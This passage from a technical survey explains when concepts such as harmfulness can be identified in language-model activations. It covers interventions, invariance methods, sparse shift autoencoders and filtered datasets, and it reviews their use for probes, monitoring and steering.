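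The two-environment calculation then produces the same error as a method that ignores causal effects within pairs. Suppose vocabulary is c₂ = 0.5c₁ + e₂, where c₁ is harmfulness and e₂ is noise with variance 1, and harmfulness again has variance 1 on one website and 4 on the other. The calculation recovers harmfulness but returns e₂ instead of vocabulary.

### Perfect and soft interventions

More generally, any vocabulary feature of the form c₂ − kc₁ fits these two datasets, where k is the amount of harmfulness the feature subtracts. Such a feature implies that harmfulness affects "vocabulary" with strength 0.5 − k. The correct feature has k = 0, and the noise has k = 0.5. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) opens with a similar example, in which a model with a causal link and a model without one produce the same two covariance matrices.

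A perfect intervention on vocabulary removes the ambiguity. Suppose volunteers write requests for various purposes, and a random number determines how alarming their words must be. In this third dataset, c₂ is unrelated to c₁, so the covariance between harmfulness and the candidate feature is −k, which is zero only for the correct feature. We can then return to the original dataset, where harmfulness and vocabulary have a covariance of 0.5, and conclude that harmfulness affects vocabulary with strength 0.5.

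A soft intervention gives less information. Suppose a website asks its users to avoid alarming words, which reduces the effect of harmfulness on vocabulary from 0.5 to 0.2. The candidate's implied effect is 0.5 − k before the change and 0.2 − k after it. Every value of k is still possible, so we can't identify vocabulary. But no value of k makes both effects zero, so we learn that harmfulness affects vocabulary. If the intervention instead changes only the variance of the noise, the implied effect is 0.5 − k in both datasets. Setting k to 0.5 then makes both effects zero, so we can't tell whether harmfulness affects vocabulary.

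Squires and colleagues extend this reasoning to d concepts with linear causal effects and a linear mixing map. One baseline dataset and one perfect intervention on each concept identify all the concepts and the causal graph. Soft interventions identify only which concepts directly or indirectly cause which others, and only if they do more than change the noise. The learner needn't know which concept each intervention targets.

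The proof uses precision matrices, the inverses of the covariance matrices. Each concept's mechanism contributes one term to the activations' precision matrix, and an intervention replaces only the target's term. If the target has no causes, the old and new terms are multiples of each other, so the difference between the precision matrices before and after the intervention has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector. For the intervention on harmfulness, the rows are multiples of (1, −1), which is the correct probe. If the target has causes, the difference has rank two. An algorithm can therefore first find the concepts without causes, then remove their directions and repeat the process for the concepts they affect.

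In the worst case, d interventions are also necessary, because several models can fit if even one concept is not intervened on. Pairs require less: those in which only vocabulary changes identify both concepts in the example, because harmfulness is the quantity that stays constant within each pair. Without pairs, we can check only whether a quantity's distribution stays constant. If the intervention gives vocabulary a variance of 4, the variance of the mixture 2.75c₁ + c₂ stays the same, as does the variance of harmfulness, so either could be the concept that the intervention did not change.

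The amount of data needed may also be a problem. In simulations by Squires and colleagues with five concepts, their method's errors shrank as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. They also built a more realistic simulation from measurements of 90,000 lung-cancer cells. Their method recovered this model too, but the effects in the model were weaker, so they used between 1 million and 100 million simulated samples.

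### Interventions with nonlinear mixing

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) obtains nearly the same results for any smooth invertible mixing map, if the concepts are Gaussian and affect each other linearly. A baseline and one perfect intervention per concept identify the concepts and their causal relations up to permutation and scaling. Soft interventions identify only the causal order, but if all of them change only the noise, every causal graph fits the data.

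Their proof first reduces the problem to the linear one. The log-likelihood ratio between an intervention's dataset and the baseline is a quadratic function of only the target concept and its direct causes. The shapes of these functions across all the interventions determine the mixing map up to a linear transformation, so the linear theory applies. They also give counterexamples showing that the result fails if nothing is assumed about the noise distribution or if the interventions set concepts to constants.

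To apply the theory, Buchholz and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish each intervention's dataset from the baseline. With 5 or 10 concepts and nonlinear mixing, it reached an MCC of 0.93 to 0.99, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. On images of 2, 5 and 10 balls, where the concepts were the balls' coordinates, its MCC was 0.87, 0.94 and 0.89.

These interventions shifted the target's average and changed its variance. In a test with linear mixing and no shifts, the same kind of network had an MCC of only 0.05. The concepts were still identifiable under the theorem, but training often failed to find the best solution. A version restricted to linear functions scored 0.90 on the same data.

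Soft interventions may be enough when the causal effects are nonlinear. In *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023) assume a polynomial mixing map, which is restrictive enough that a single dataset already identifies the concepts up to a linear transformation. With at least one soft intervention on each concept, they recover the causal model up to an equivalence class and can predict the effects of unseen combinations of interventions.

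Their main condition is that an intervention's effects do not cancel out in any weighted combination of concepts. Suppose harmfulness affects vocabulary with strength 1, one intervention raises average harmfulness by 1, and another raises average vocabulary by 1. The first leaves c₂ − c₁ unchanged, so in a rival model c₂ − c₁ can be a cause of c₂, with the targets of the two interventions swapped. This model fits all the data but has the wrong concepts and causal order. The running example also fails the condition, because c₂ − 0.5c₁ always equals the noise.

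*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows both the causal effects and the smooth mixing map to be nonlinear. Its theorem for any number of concepts requires two different perfect interventions on each concept. For example, two groups of volunteers might write requests under random instructions about vocabulary, which call for mild words on average in one group and more alarming words in the other. The likelihood ratio between the two datasets depends only on vocabulary, because everything else about how the requests arise is the same. In any rival model that fits the data, this ratio must depend on only one concept, so that concept must be vocabulary, perhaps on a distorted scale.

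This argument needs no baseline dataset, but the researcher must know which two datasets have the same target, even if they don't know what the target is. The ratio of the two distributions must also always rise or always fall as the concept increases, as it does for two Gaussians with different means and the same variance. The theorem also assumes that the number of concepts is known and that causal effects don't cancel out.

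Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that two concepts can be identified from a baseline and one perfect intervention on each. The difficult part of the proof is ruling out an alternative model that swaps the targets, attributing the intervention on harmfulness to vocabulary and vice versa. Such a model can fit the data only if the mechanisms before and after intervention match each other in a very particular way, which the theorem assumes they do not. They expect a similar result for more concepts, but a proof would have to exclude n! − 1 ways of mixing up n targets.

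In an experiment with two concepts and 50 simulated processes, the model with the correct graph and intervention targets usually fit held-out data best, and only that model recovered the concepts with an MCC close to 1. This approach requires training a separate model for each possible combination of graph and targets, which would be impractical with even a moderate number of concepts.

### Fewer and less tidy interventions

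A language model may have thousands of concepts, so intervening on each one separately is unrealistic. One solution is to identify only n chosen concepts, which takes n + 2 datasets under a related theory. Another is to change many concepts in each dataset.

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that, in the linear case, the number of environments needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Each intervention holds several concepts constant, and the learner doesn't know which ones. For any two concepts, some environment must hold the first constant but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Four environments can satisfy this condition for six concepts if each concept is held constant in a different pair of environments. Ten environments can satisfy it for 252.

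When a concept is constant, its column contributes nothing to the covariance matrix, so the activations vary only in the directions of the remaining columns. Suppose that harmfulness, one of the six concepts, is constant in environments 1 and 2 and varies in 3 and 4. Every other concept is constant in at least one of environments 3 and 4, so the column for harmfulness is the only direction in which the activations vary in both. The learner can work out which concepts are constant in which environments by counting the directions that different environments share.

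To find the causal graph, the method also needs baseline data at two noise levels, with a different variance ratio for each concept. It compares the two covariance matrices using an eigenvector calculation like the one for the two websites. The method has already found A by this point, so we can tell concepts from noise and recover the causal effects.

Lee and colleagues also estimate how much data the method needs. The error in A shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Under the guarantee for an earlier method, which used interventions on single concepts, halving the error would take sixteen times as much. The sample needed to find a causal link grows with the square of the number of concepts and the inverse square of the link's strength, so weak links are harder to find. The theory also assumes that the concepts account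 for all the variation in the activations. In real activations, other sources of variation would make it harder to detect that a direction had disappeared.

Archives of real texts are unlikely to hold any concept exactly constant. A crime forum and a cooking site probably differ in many concepts at once, with every causal effect changed in strength but none removed. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) argues that a realistic theory should allow soft and hard interventions on one or several concepts, without requiring us to know the targets or which datasets share a target. Many existing results fail at least one of these requirements.

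Some work has relaxed one or two of the requirements at a time. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists results by Varici and colleagues for unknown interventions on several concepts under linear mixing. It also lists their results for hard interventions under more general conditions, when nobody knows which datasets share a target. The table summarises the main results described so far.

| Work | Concepts | Mixing map | Data | What they recover |
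|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues | Independent within each environment | Nonlinear | Sufficiently varied environments | Each concept, up to order and a change of scale, if more than the means change |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear effects | Linear | Baseline and one intervention per concept | Perfect: concepts and graph. Soft: causal order |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear effects, Gaussian | Nonlinear | Baseline and one intervention per concept | Perfect: concepts and graph. Soft: causal order |
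| Zhang and colleagues | Effects that no weighted combination can hide | Polynomial | Baseline and at least one soft intervention per concept | Causal model, up to an equivalence class |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | General effects | Nonlinear | Two perfect interventions per concept, matched by target | Concepts, up to order and a smooth change of scale, and graph |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear effects | Linear | About log d environments that fix several of d concepts, and a baseline at two noise levels | Concepts and graph |

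All these results require that the activations uniquely determine the concept values. This requirement would fail if a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions and many of them vary at once.

### Looking for what stays the same

A researcher can also look for relationships that hold in every environment, instead of using the differences between environments to separate concepts. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016 for directly observed variables. The method searches for sets of variables that predict an outcome in the same way, and with the same distribution of errors, in every environment. If no intervention acts on the outcome itself, its direct causes form such a set, while variables that are merely correlated with it tend to fail the test.

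Language models don't come with a list of candidate variables, but invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky et al., 2019) doesn't need one because it learns features from raw data. It selects features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment and, among these, the ones that give the lowest average error. In principle, this should favour harmfulness over alarming vocabulary, because the link between alarming words and harmful purposes varies from one website to another.

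However, the wrong feature can pass this test. Suppose we want to predict harmfulness, which has variance 1, and vocabulary is b times harmfulness plus noise of variance 1. The best prediction from vocabulary multiplies it by b/(b² + 1). This factor is 0.4 whether b is 0.5 or 2, so the same predictor is optimal in two environments with these values. Its average squared error is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Invariant causal prediction would reject it because the errors differ, but invariant risk minimisation compares only the optimal predictors.

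The method might even select vocabulary over a genuine measure of harmfulness. If the activations contain harmfulness only with added noise of variance 2, the best prediction from this noisy measure has an error of 0.67 in both environments, while the vocabulary predictor's error averages 0.5. But in a new environment where vocabulary is unrelated to harmfulness, the vocabulary predictor's error rises to 1.16, which is worse than always guessing the average harmfulness, and the noisy measure's error is still 0.67.

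The two values of b match by coincidence, but a learner with many misleading features can often combine them to produce such a match. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in 2020 that, in a linear setting, invariant risk minimisation can fail unless there are more environments than features whose relationship with the label varies. They also found that, in the nonlinear case, it can fail badly on data that differ too much from the training environments, even though it was designed to handle such data.

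Even when invariant risk minimisation succeeds, it finds a good predictor for one label but doesn't necessarily separate the concepts behind that label. Zhang and colleagues distinguish it from their own approach because it doesn't completely learn the hidden variables. That limitation may be acceptable for a warning system, but it's a problem for steering, which requires knowing how a concept affects the activations. Both uses require labelled data from every environment.

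Invariance can also help without labels. In 2024, Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang proposed looking for concepts with a property, such as variance or range, that stays stable across many domains. In the example of the two websites with independent concepts, vocabulary (h₂) and its multiples are the only weighted sums of the activations that have the same variance on both websites. Their theorems allow soft interventions on several concepts at once, which is closer to how real datasets differ, but they separate the stable concepts from the rest only as a group and do not identify each one. If politeness were also stable, it could remain mixed with vocabulary.

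Yao and colleagues argued in the same year that many methods of causal representation learning rely on invariance, including those that use pairs or interventions. Some concepts keep the same values across a counterfactual pair, while an intervention leaves the mechanism of every concept it doesn't target the same as in the baseline dataset. In their account, the invariance need not have a causal origin, so researchers can combine any constraints they have good reason to believe. For language models, they could combine a few clean pairs for harmfulness with text from several websites on which politeness has about the same variance.

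## Do the guarantees for pairs carry over to language models?

Two properties of language models make the earlier theorems hard to apply. A model probably represents far more concepts than it has activation dimensions, so its activations do not determine the value of every concept. Rewriting a text also tends to change several concepts at once, usually without a record of which ones. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) for this situation. An extended version of the paper in 2026 added more models and comparisons.

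### Subtracting what stayed the same

SSAEs rely on the linear mixing map, h = Ac. If the two texts of a pair have concept values c and c′, their activations differ by A(c′ − c). A concept with the same value in both texts contributes nothing to this difference, whatever that value is. If only n concepts ever change within a pair anywhere in the dataset, we can drop the other columns of A and write the difference as Bd, where B contains the columns for those n concepts and d lists their changes. The other concepts may still vary from one pair to the next.

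For example, suppose that the model with two activations also represents politeness, c₃, so that h₁ = c₁ + c₂ and h₂ = c₂ + c₃. The two activations don't determine the values of all three concepts. But if politeness never changes within a pair, every difference in activations is still a combination of (1, 0) and (1, 1), the columns for harmfulness and alarming vocabulary.

This identifies only changes in concepts, not their levels. The probe h₁ − h₂ now equals c₁ − c₃. Within a pair, it correctly measures the change in harmfulness. But a single request with harmfulness 1 and politeness 1 scores 0, the same as a request with neither. An SSAE can therefore provide steering vectors and compare two versions of a text, but a monitor that scores one text at a time may need more than this theory guarantees.

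### The training objective and its assumptions

An SSAE has an encoder that turns each activation difference into n features and a decoder that rebuilds the difference from them. Both are linear, apart from added constants. Training minimises the average squared reconstruction error while keeping the average number of non-zero features to at most β. Each decoder column then serves as a steering vector for one concept.

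The theory makes four assumptions:

1. The mixing map is linear.
2. The columns of B are linearly independent, so no combination of changes in the varying concepts leaves the activations the same. This requires at least as many activation dimensions as varying concepts.
3. The changes in the data span all n dimensions of the space of varying concepts.
4. The changes are diverse. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change every other varying concept. When several concepts change together, the amounts must also vary continuously, with no exact linear relation between them.

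The first proposition uses only the first three assumptions and no sparsity limit. Let R be the encoder's matrix and Q the decoder's. The true columns can reconstruct every difference perfectly, so any optimal SSAE must do so too. Hence Bd = QRBd for every change d in the data, and since the changes span the whole space, B = QRB. The n × n matrix RB must be invertible, because otherwise QRB would have lower rank than B. Therefore Q = BL, where L is the inverse of RB.

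This is only linear equivalence, so adding one decoder column to the activations could change every varying concept at once.

The second proposition adds the diversity assumption and sets β to the true average number of changed concepts. Every optimal solution then recovers the changes in the varying concepts, and the columns for those concepts, up to permutation and scaling. The proof adapts a 2023 counting argument by Lachapelle and colleagues.

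### Why the true concepts give the sparsest description

Suppose three concepts vary, and each data pair changes two of them, with all three combinations equally common. A rival description that replaces concept 1 with the sum of concepts 1 and 2 still reconstructs every difference perfectly, since subtracting concept 2 from the sum recovers concept 1.

| Concepts that changed | Changes in the true description | Changes in the rival description |
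|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 7/3 |

With β set to 2, the sparsity limit excludes the rival because its sum changes whenever either concept does. In the last kind of pair, the sum changes even though concept 1 stays the same, so the rival requires three changes where two are enough.

The general proof matches each true concept with a learned feature that depends on it, which is always possible because L is invertible. If the amounts by which concepts change vary continuously, a feature that blends several concepts is zero only when all of them stay the same, apart from coincidences with probability zero. Each feature is therefore non-zero at least as often as its matching concept changes. A feature that also depends on a second concept is non-zero more often, because the diversity assumption guarantees some pairs in which the second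 concept changes and the first does not. Therefore, only features that depend on a single concept can meet the limit.

Nobody knows the right value of β for real texts. If we set it to 7/3 in the example, both descriptions pass. Joshi and colleagues chose their settings by looking for agreement between training runs. They also replaced the number of non-zero features with the sum of the features' absolute values, because standard training methods can't minimise a count directly. They therefore trained their networks on a somewhat different problem from the one in the proposition.

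### When two descriptions tie

If concepts 1 and 2 always change together, their sum changes exactly when concept 1 does. Suppose half the pairs change concepts 1 and 2 and the other half change only concept 3. The true description and one that replaces concept 1 with the sum then both average 1.5 changes per pair, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer the true one. Similarly, if every edit that makes a request more harmful also makes its vocabulary more alarming, and no edit changes either alone, an SSAE cannot separate harmfulness from alarming vocabulary.

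Exact cancellation causes another tie. Suppose the three kinds of pairs are again equally common, but whenever concepts 1 and 2 change together, one rises by exactly as much as the other falls. Their changes then sum to zero, so the rival needs only one change for these pairs. Its average is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2, the same as the true description's. If these pairs made up half the data and the other two kinds a quarter each, the rival's average would be 1.75, lower than the true description's.

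Cancellation is a danger whenever changes come in fixed sizes. Joshi and colleagues list changes with finitely many possible values as a case that violates their fourth assumption. One of their datasets contains word pairs that change grammatical or natural gender, pairs that change language, and pairs that change both, in equal numbers. If each change always had the same size and direction, there would be only three difference vectors: a for gender, b for language, and a + b for both. Each of these is a sum or difference of the other two. Describing the pairs with a and b takes 4/3 changes per pair on average. Describing them with a and a + b takes the same number, because b can be written as (a + b) − a.

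In a real model, the change from "king" to "queen" probably differs in size from the change from "actor" to "actress", which might break the tie. The penalty on absolute values might also break the tie, because it depends on the size of the changes as well as their number. But neither is part of the theorem's explanation for success.

Causal effects between concepts also create exact relations. In the earlier example, where harmfulness raises vocabulary with strength 0.5, every edit to harmfulness also changes vocabulary by half as much. If such edits and edits to vocabulary alone are equally common, the true description averages 1.5 changes per pair, but a description in terms of each concept's noise averages only 1. The SSAE would therefore learn the noise description, the same error made by the earlier methods that ignored causal effects. The theory allows concept values to be correlated,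 but it still requires some pairs in which the cause changes and its effect does not.

### How well SSAEs recover concepts

The method worked almost perfectly on artificial data that satisfied the assumptions. Joshi and colleagues generated changes in 3, 4 and 10 concepts, with up to 7 changing at once, and mixed them with a linear map. The SSAE's MCC was at least 0.99 each time. An autoencoder without the sparsity limit scored between 0.77 and 0.87.

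The 2025 tests on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model are harder to interpret. The true concept values were unknown, so the researchers computed the MCC between pairs of training runs. A high score therefore showed that the runs agreed, but they could have agreed on something other than the intended concept. The SSAE scored 0.99 on several sets of word pairs and 0.95 on pairs made from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions with true answers and common false ones.

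Several of these datasets could not test the value of sparsity because, by design, they vary only one concept. With one concept, L is a single number, so linear equivalence already means recovery up to scale. As expected, the autoencoder without a sparsity limit scored 0.98 for translations from English to French, only slightly less than the SSAE. It scored 0.88 on TruthfulQA.

The hardest dataset used phrases such as "purple toroidal shoe", with ten possible values each for shape, colour and object. Each contrast between two values of an attribute, such as red and blue, counted as a separate concept, giving 45 per attribute and 135 in total. The SSAE scored 0.91, compared with 0.66 without sparsity, but the theorem probably doesn't cover this case. If each value adds its own fixed vector to the activations, the change from red to blue plus the change from blue to green equals the change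 from red to green. The 45 colour contrasts then span at most 9 dimensions, and all 135 contrasts span at most 27, which violates the theorem's assumption of linearly independent columns.

The 2026 experiments compared SSAEs with other methods on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The most impressive result was on a dataset with two correlated concepts, translation from English to French and from English to German. The SSAE had an MCC of 0.905, compared with 0.576 for GemmaScope, a published collection of SAEs for Gemma models. But each pair involved only one of the two concepts, which is the easiest case for the theory because the differences should fall near two separate lines. This result doesn't show that an SSAE can separate concepts that change together.

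The advantage mostly disappears on behaviours that matter for safety. For refusal, the SSAE scored 0.623 against 0.612, a gap within the reported spread between runs, while a linear probe reached 0.900. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the SSAE scored 0.707 and the probe 1.000. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labels for the concept being tested. But someone who builds pairs to contrast refusal with compliance already has these labels, since they know which text is which.

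Scores were generally lower on Pythia, a family of open models built for research:

| Pairs | SSAE | Existing SAE for Pythia | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| English to French or German | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Refusal | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Sycophancy | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

The large lead over an existing SAE on correlated concepts was therefore specific to Gemma. On Pythia, the SSAE still did much better than SAEs that the researchers trained on the paired data, which scored between 0.52 and 0.55.

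Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), whose team included two of the SSAE researchers, ran a broader test in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated about 380,000 sentences from an artificial grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then made two of the labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together increasingly often in the training data. SSAEs did best or nearly best among the unlabelled methods, and their MCC stayed about the same even when the correlation was complete. The theory would predict this if the pairs still changed the two concepts separately. Probes got worse beyond a correlation of 0.5 but remained ahead up to about 0.9.

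In the same study, most features from SSAEs and other SAEs responded to only one concept, but the information about each concept was spread over several features. A probe generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy stopped improving, so the features did not recover the concepts up to permutation and scaling. Steering a single feature also often changed other concepts.

### Whether the vectors can steer

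Joshi and colleagues tested whether a steering vector works on a kind of word that was not in its training pairs. They learned a vector for translation from English to French using household objects, added it to the Llama activations for English names of professions, and compared the results with the activations for the French names. The SSAE's vectors brought the activations closer to the French ones than the alternatives did, as measured by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. This is evidence that the vector captured something about language and not only about household objects. But similar activations need not produce similar text, and the 2025 paper recommended testing on generated text as well.

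The later version did so with gender. The researchers trained an SSAE on contrasting prompts from Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies, and added one of its vectors to Gemma's activations near the output. One prompt began with a physicist working late in the laboratory. Without steering, all three published continuations used male pronouns. At a strength of 1, one of three used female pronouns, and at a strength of 2, all three did.

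The examples also show side effects. One continuation ungrammatically had the physicist working late "to her most recent project". At a strength of 5, another had the physicist working late to "sheathe the sun in silence" and then called the physicist "he", while a third began in Japanese with the word for "she". A steered story about a chief executive included "sheathed her knife", followed by "He paused". The vector may have made the letters "she" more likely without always making the character female. If so, it affected the intended pronouns but didn't cleanly represent the concept of gender. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often each problem occurs.

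Nobody knows how many features an SSAE should have, either. The propositions assume exactly one per varying concept, but the later language-model experiments used encoders as wide as the activation vector. Using more features than the number of concepts meant to vary lowered the MCC from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 on the word pairs, and from 0.93 to 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Yet the larger encoders produced better steering vectors on every dataset, as measured by cosine similarity.

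One possible explanation is that the extra features divide one concept among themselves. Another is that they represent unintended differences between the texts, which a smaller encoder would have to mix into the target's vector. Joshi and colleagues could not tell whether the concepts had become more entangled. They had earlier found that higher MCCs went with better steering, but these results suggest that a developer can't choose an SSAE for steering by its MCC alone.

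### More concepts than dimensions

SSAEs need the number of varying concepts to be at most the number of activation dimensions, which may be a few thousand. A model's total number of concepts could be far larger. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that, under the linear representation hypothesis, if each text uses few enough features, one layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, and later layers can still read them easily. The SSAE's guarantee therefore depends on keeping most concepts fixed within each pair.

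Another approach allows more columns than dimensions but relies on each text using only a few of them. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that each text has at most K active features, with no negative values. They also assume that no combination of up to 2K columns comes close to cancelling out. Two different sets of feature values then can't produce the same activations, because subtracting one set from the other would give a combination of at most 2K columns that cancels out.

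This lets us recover the feature values once we know the columns. To show that the columns are unique, Peng and colleagues also assume that every group of K features occurs together in some possible texts, in freely varying amounts. Then any set of columns that describes all texts exactly, satisfies the same conditions and has the same size and sparsity must be the true set, possibly in a different order. A smaller set would need at least 2K features for some texts. As with pairs, the true concepts can be identified because alternatives need more features to describe the same data, but no method can separate two features that always occur together.

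The theory also predicts that small SAEs should find the most common features and that larger ones should keep them. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that convert texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in every larger size, up to 131,072 features. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of SAEs trained on different data. This is more agreement than we might expect from earlier results on SAEs trained from different starting weights. It supports the idea of stable features, but not necessarily the idea that any of them corresponds to harmfulness or deception.

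Other papers derive related conditions differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* requires low reconstruction error, dense sampling of the activations, sufficiently distinct directions for concepts that occur together, and varied combinations of concepts. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves linear equivalence for a sparse model with enough neurons. It finds that when there are too few, each concept is spread across many neurons, but sparse methods can still recover it.

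SSAEs have a weaker geometric requirement than the classical guarantees for sparse features. The varying columns only have to be linearly independent, however small the angles between them. But SSAEs also need pairs that hold most concepts fixed.

### Are random pairs enough?

Joshi and colleagues argue that such pairs are easy to collect. In 2025 they suggested using social media posts and their replies, and in the later version they say the assumptions cover even two snippets drawn uniformly at random from existing datasets. If that were true in general, anyone with a large collection of text could obtain the guarantee, but it is true only for unusual collections.

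Any concept that varies in the collection can differ between two random texts. Subtracting one text's activation vector from the other's removes only what is the same throughout the collection, such as the effect of a shared prompt template, and subtracting the average activation vector would remove that too. In a broad collection, the varying concepts could easily outnumber the activation dimensions, which would violate the second assumption.

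The diversity assumption is harder to satisfy because each concept must stay exactly the same in some pairs, and two random texts almost never have the same formality or emotional tone. If three such graded concepts vary, all three differ in every random pair. The true description then has three changes per pair on average, but so does any invertible mixture of the concepts. Sparsity therefore cannot identify any of the three concepts.

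Random pairs can meet this condition if most concepts are completely absent from most texts. If each concept appears in 5% of texts, independently of the others, then two random texts both lack a given concept about 90% of the time, so it doesn't change in most pairs. But the counting argument also applies to concept values, not just changes in them, so in this case we could use single texts instead of pairs. Pairing would make the problem slightly harder, because a concept that appears in 5% of texts changes in nearly 10% of random pairs.

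Random pairing is more plausible for narrow collections with a fixed set of attributes. Two random phrases from the shape, colour and object dataset have the same colour one time in ten, and nothing outside the three attributes varies much. For ordinary text, someone has to choose or write pairs that keep most concepts fixed, and even careful edits can change more than intended. The language-model experiments by Joshi and colleagues used pairs constructed to contrast particular concepts, so they do not test the claim about random pairs.

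## Can filtered datasets or the model's own behaviour replace pairs?

Writing pairs that keep most concepts fixed is laborious, so researchers have looked for supervision that is easier to collect. They can filter existing texts for a concept, or group prompts by how the model responds to them. Neither approach needs two versions of the same text, but both need some examples in which a concept appears without the others that usually accompany it. Mueller and colleagues point out that, in theory, a couple of such examples can be enough.

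### Filtering for a concept

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, assume that an unknown map produces the data from points in a hidden space. The map can be any differentiable function that never sends two points to the same observation. Each basic concept has a vector a, and its value at a point z is the weighted sum a·z.

In the two-concept example, we can treat the activations as the hidden space, so the vector for harmfulness is the correct probe, (1, −1). All requests with harmfulness 2 lie on the line h₁ − h₂ = 2. In a larger space, fixing one basic concept gives a flat surface with one fewer dimension, and fixing several gives a smaller subspace. The space may have far more dimensions than there are concepts of interest, and the theory is only about recovering those concepts.

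Suppose an annotator builds a filtered dataset by estimating the harmfulness of each request, with Gaussian errors of variance σ², and keeping the requests whose estimate equals some level b. The chance of keeping a request with harmfulness c₁ is proportional to exp(−(c₁ − b)²/2σ²). Multiplying the original distribution by this factor and rescaling gives the concept-conditional distribution. If the annotator filters on several concepts, each concept contributes its own factor.

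Dividing the original distribution by the filtered one cancels everything except this factor. The logarithm of the ratio is (c₁ − b)²/2σ² plus a constant, so it depends only on harmfulness, even if harmfulness and alarming vocabulary are strongly correlated.

Filtering also avoids returning the noise e₂ instead of vocabulary when harmfulness affects vocabulary, because a filter on vocabulary gives a ratio that depends only on vocabulary, whatever caused it. However, the theorem doesn't show which concept causes which.

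### Why n + 2 datasets can be enough

Suppose we want to identify only harmfulness, and σ is 1. A single filtered dataset gives us (c₁ − b)², which is the same for requests one unit above b and one unit below. A second dataset, filtered at a different level, distinguishes the two. With levels of 0 and 2, the log-ratio between the filtered datasets is 2c₁ − 2, which rises steadily with harmfulness. This uses three datasets for one concept, including the original collection.

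For n concepts, the theorem requires at least n + 1 filtered datasets and the original collection. The learner doesn't need to know which concepts each dataset was filtered on, but the datasets must satisfy two diversity conditions:

1. The combinations of filtered concepts must vary enough to separate the n squared terms. Some weighted sum of the log-ratios must also cancel all the squared terms while keeping a linear term for every concept.
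2. For any two concepts, some dataset must filter on the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse.

For example, we could filter one dataset for harmfulness at level 2, another for vocabulary at level 2, and a third for both at level 0. Adding the first two log-ratios and subtracting the third gives −2c₁ − 2c₂ plus a constant. The squares cancel and both concepts remain, as the first condition requires. If the third dataset used level 2 for both concepts instead, the concept terms would cancel too and the condition would fail. Such a cancellation has probability zero if the levels are chosen at random from a continuous range.

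The proof first determines which datasets share a filter. The log-ratio for a dataset is smallest where all its filtered concepts are at their chosen levels. These points form a surface, and each filtered concept lowers the surface's dimension by one. Counting dimensions for different groups of datasets therefore shows which concepts each dataset was filtered on. The proof then recovers the differences between levels, and finally the concepts, up to permutation, scaling and a constant shift.

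Adapting the theory by Khemakhem and colleagues to this problem would take 2n + 1 datasets for n concepts, because it treats a concept and its square as two separate unknowns. Neither this number nor the number required by Rajendran and colleagues' theory depends on the size of the hidden space. In an example from Rajendran and colleagues, their theory needs about 7 datasets to identify 5 chosen concepts among 1,000 hidden variables, while most earlier theories would need about 1,000. In their synthetic tests, with two to four concepts in spaces of three to eight dimensions, the MCC was between 0.86 and 0.98.

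With real texts, the result can only be as good as the filter. Suppose alarming words influence the annotator, so that their estimate is c₁ + 0.3c₂ plus noise. The log-ratio then depends on c₁ + 0.3c₂, so the theorem guarantees that we recover this blend. With a keyword filter, we would similarly identify the keywords. Many real filters keep every text that a classifier labels as harmful, instead of selecting texts near a particular level of harmfulness. If the classifier responds only to harmfulness, the ratio still depends only on harmfulness, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

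### An early test on truthfulness

Rajendran and colleagues also tried to make a language model more truthful, this time using pairs instead of filtered datasets. They built on inference-time intervention, a steering method that Li and colleagues published in 2023. The method averages the differences in activations between a true and a false answer to each question, then adds the result to some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

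Rajendran and colleagues weighted the average towards training questions similar to the current one. This gives each question its own steering vector, computed by multiplying a numerical summary of the question by a fixed "steering matrix". They tested this on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA with LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much steering changed the model's predictions on ordinary text.

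| Method | Accuracy | Change in other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.7% | – |
| Random vector | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Average difference | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Steering matrix | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The steering matrix gained 0.7 percentage points over the simple average but disturbed the model's other predictions considerably more. Rajendran and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It doesn't test their theorem, because they assume the model already represents truth linearly and never check whether the n + 2 datasets would identify it.

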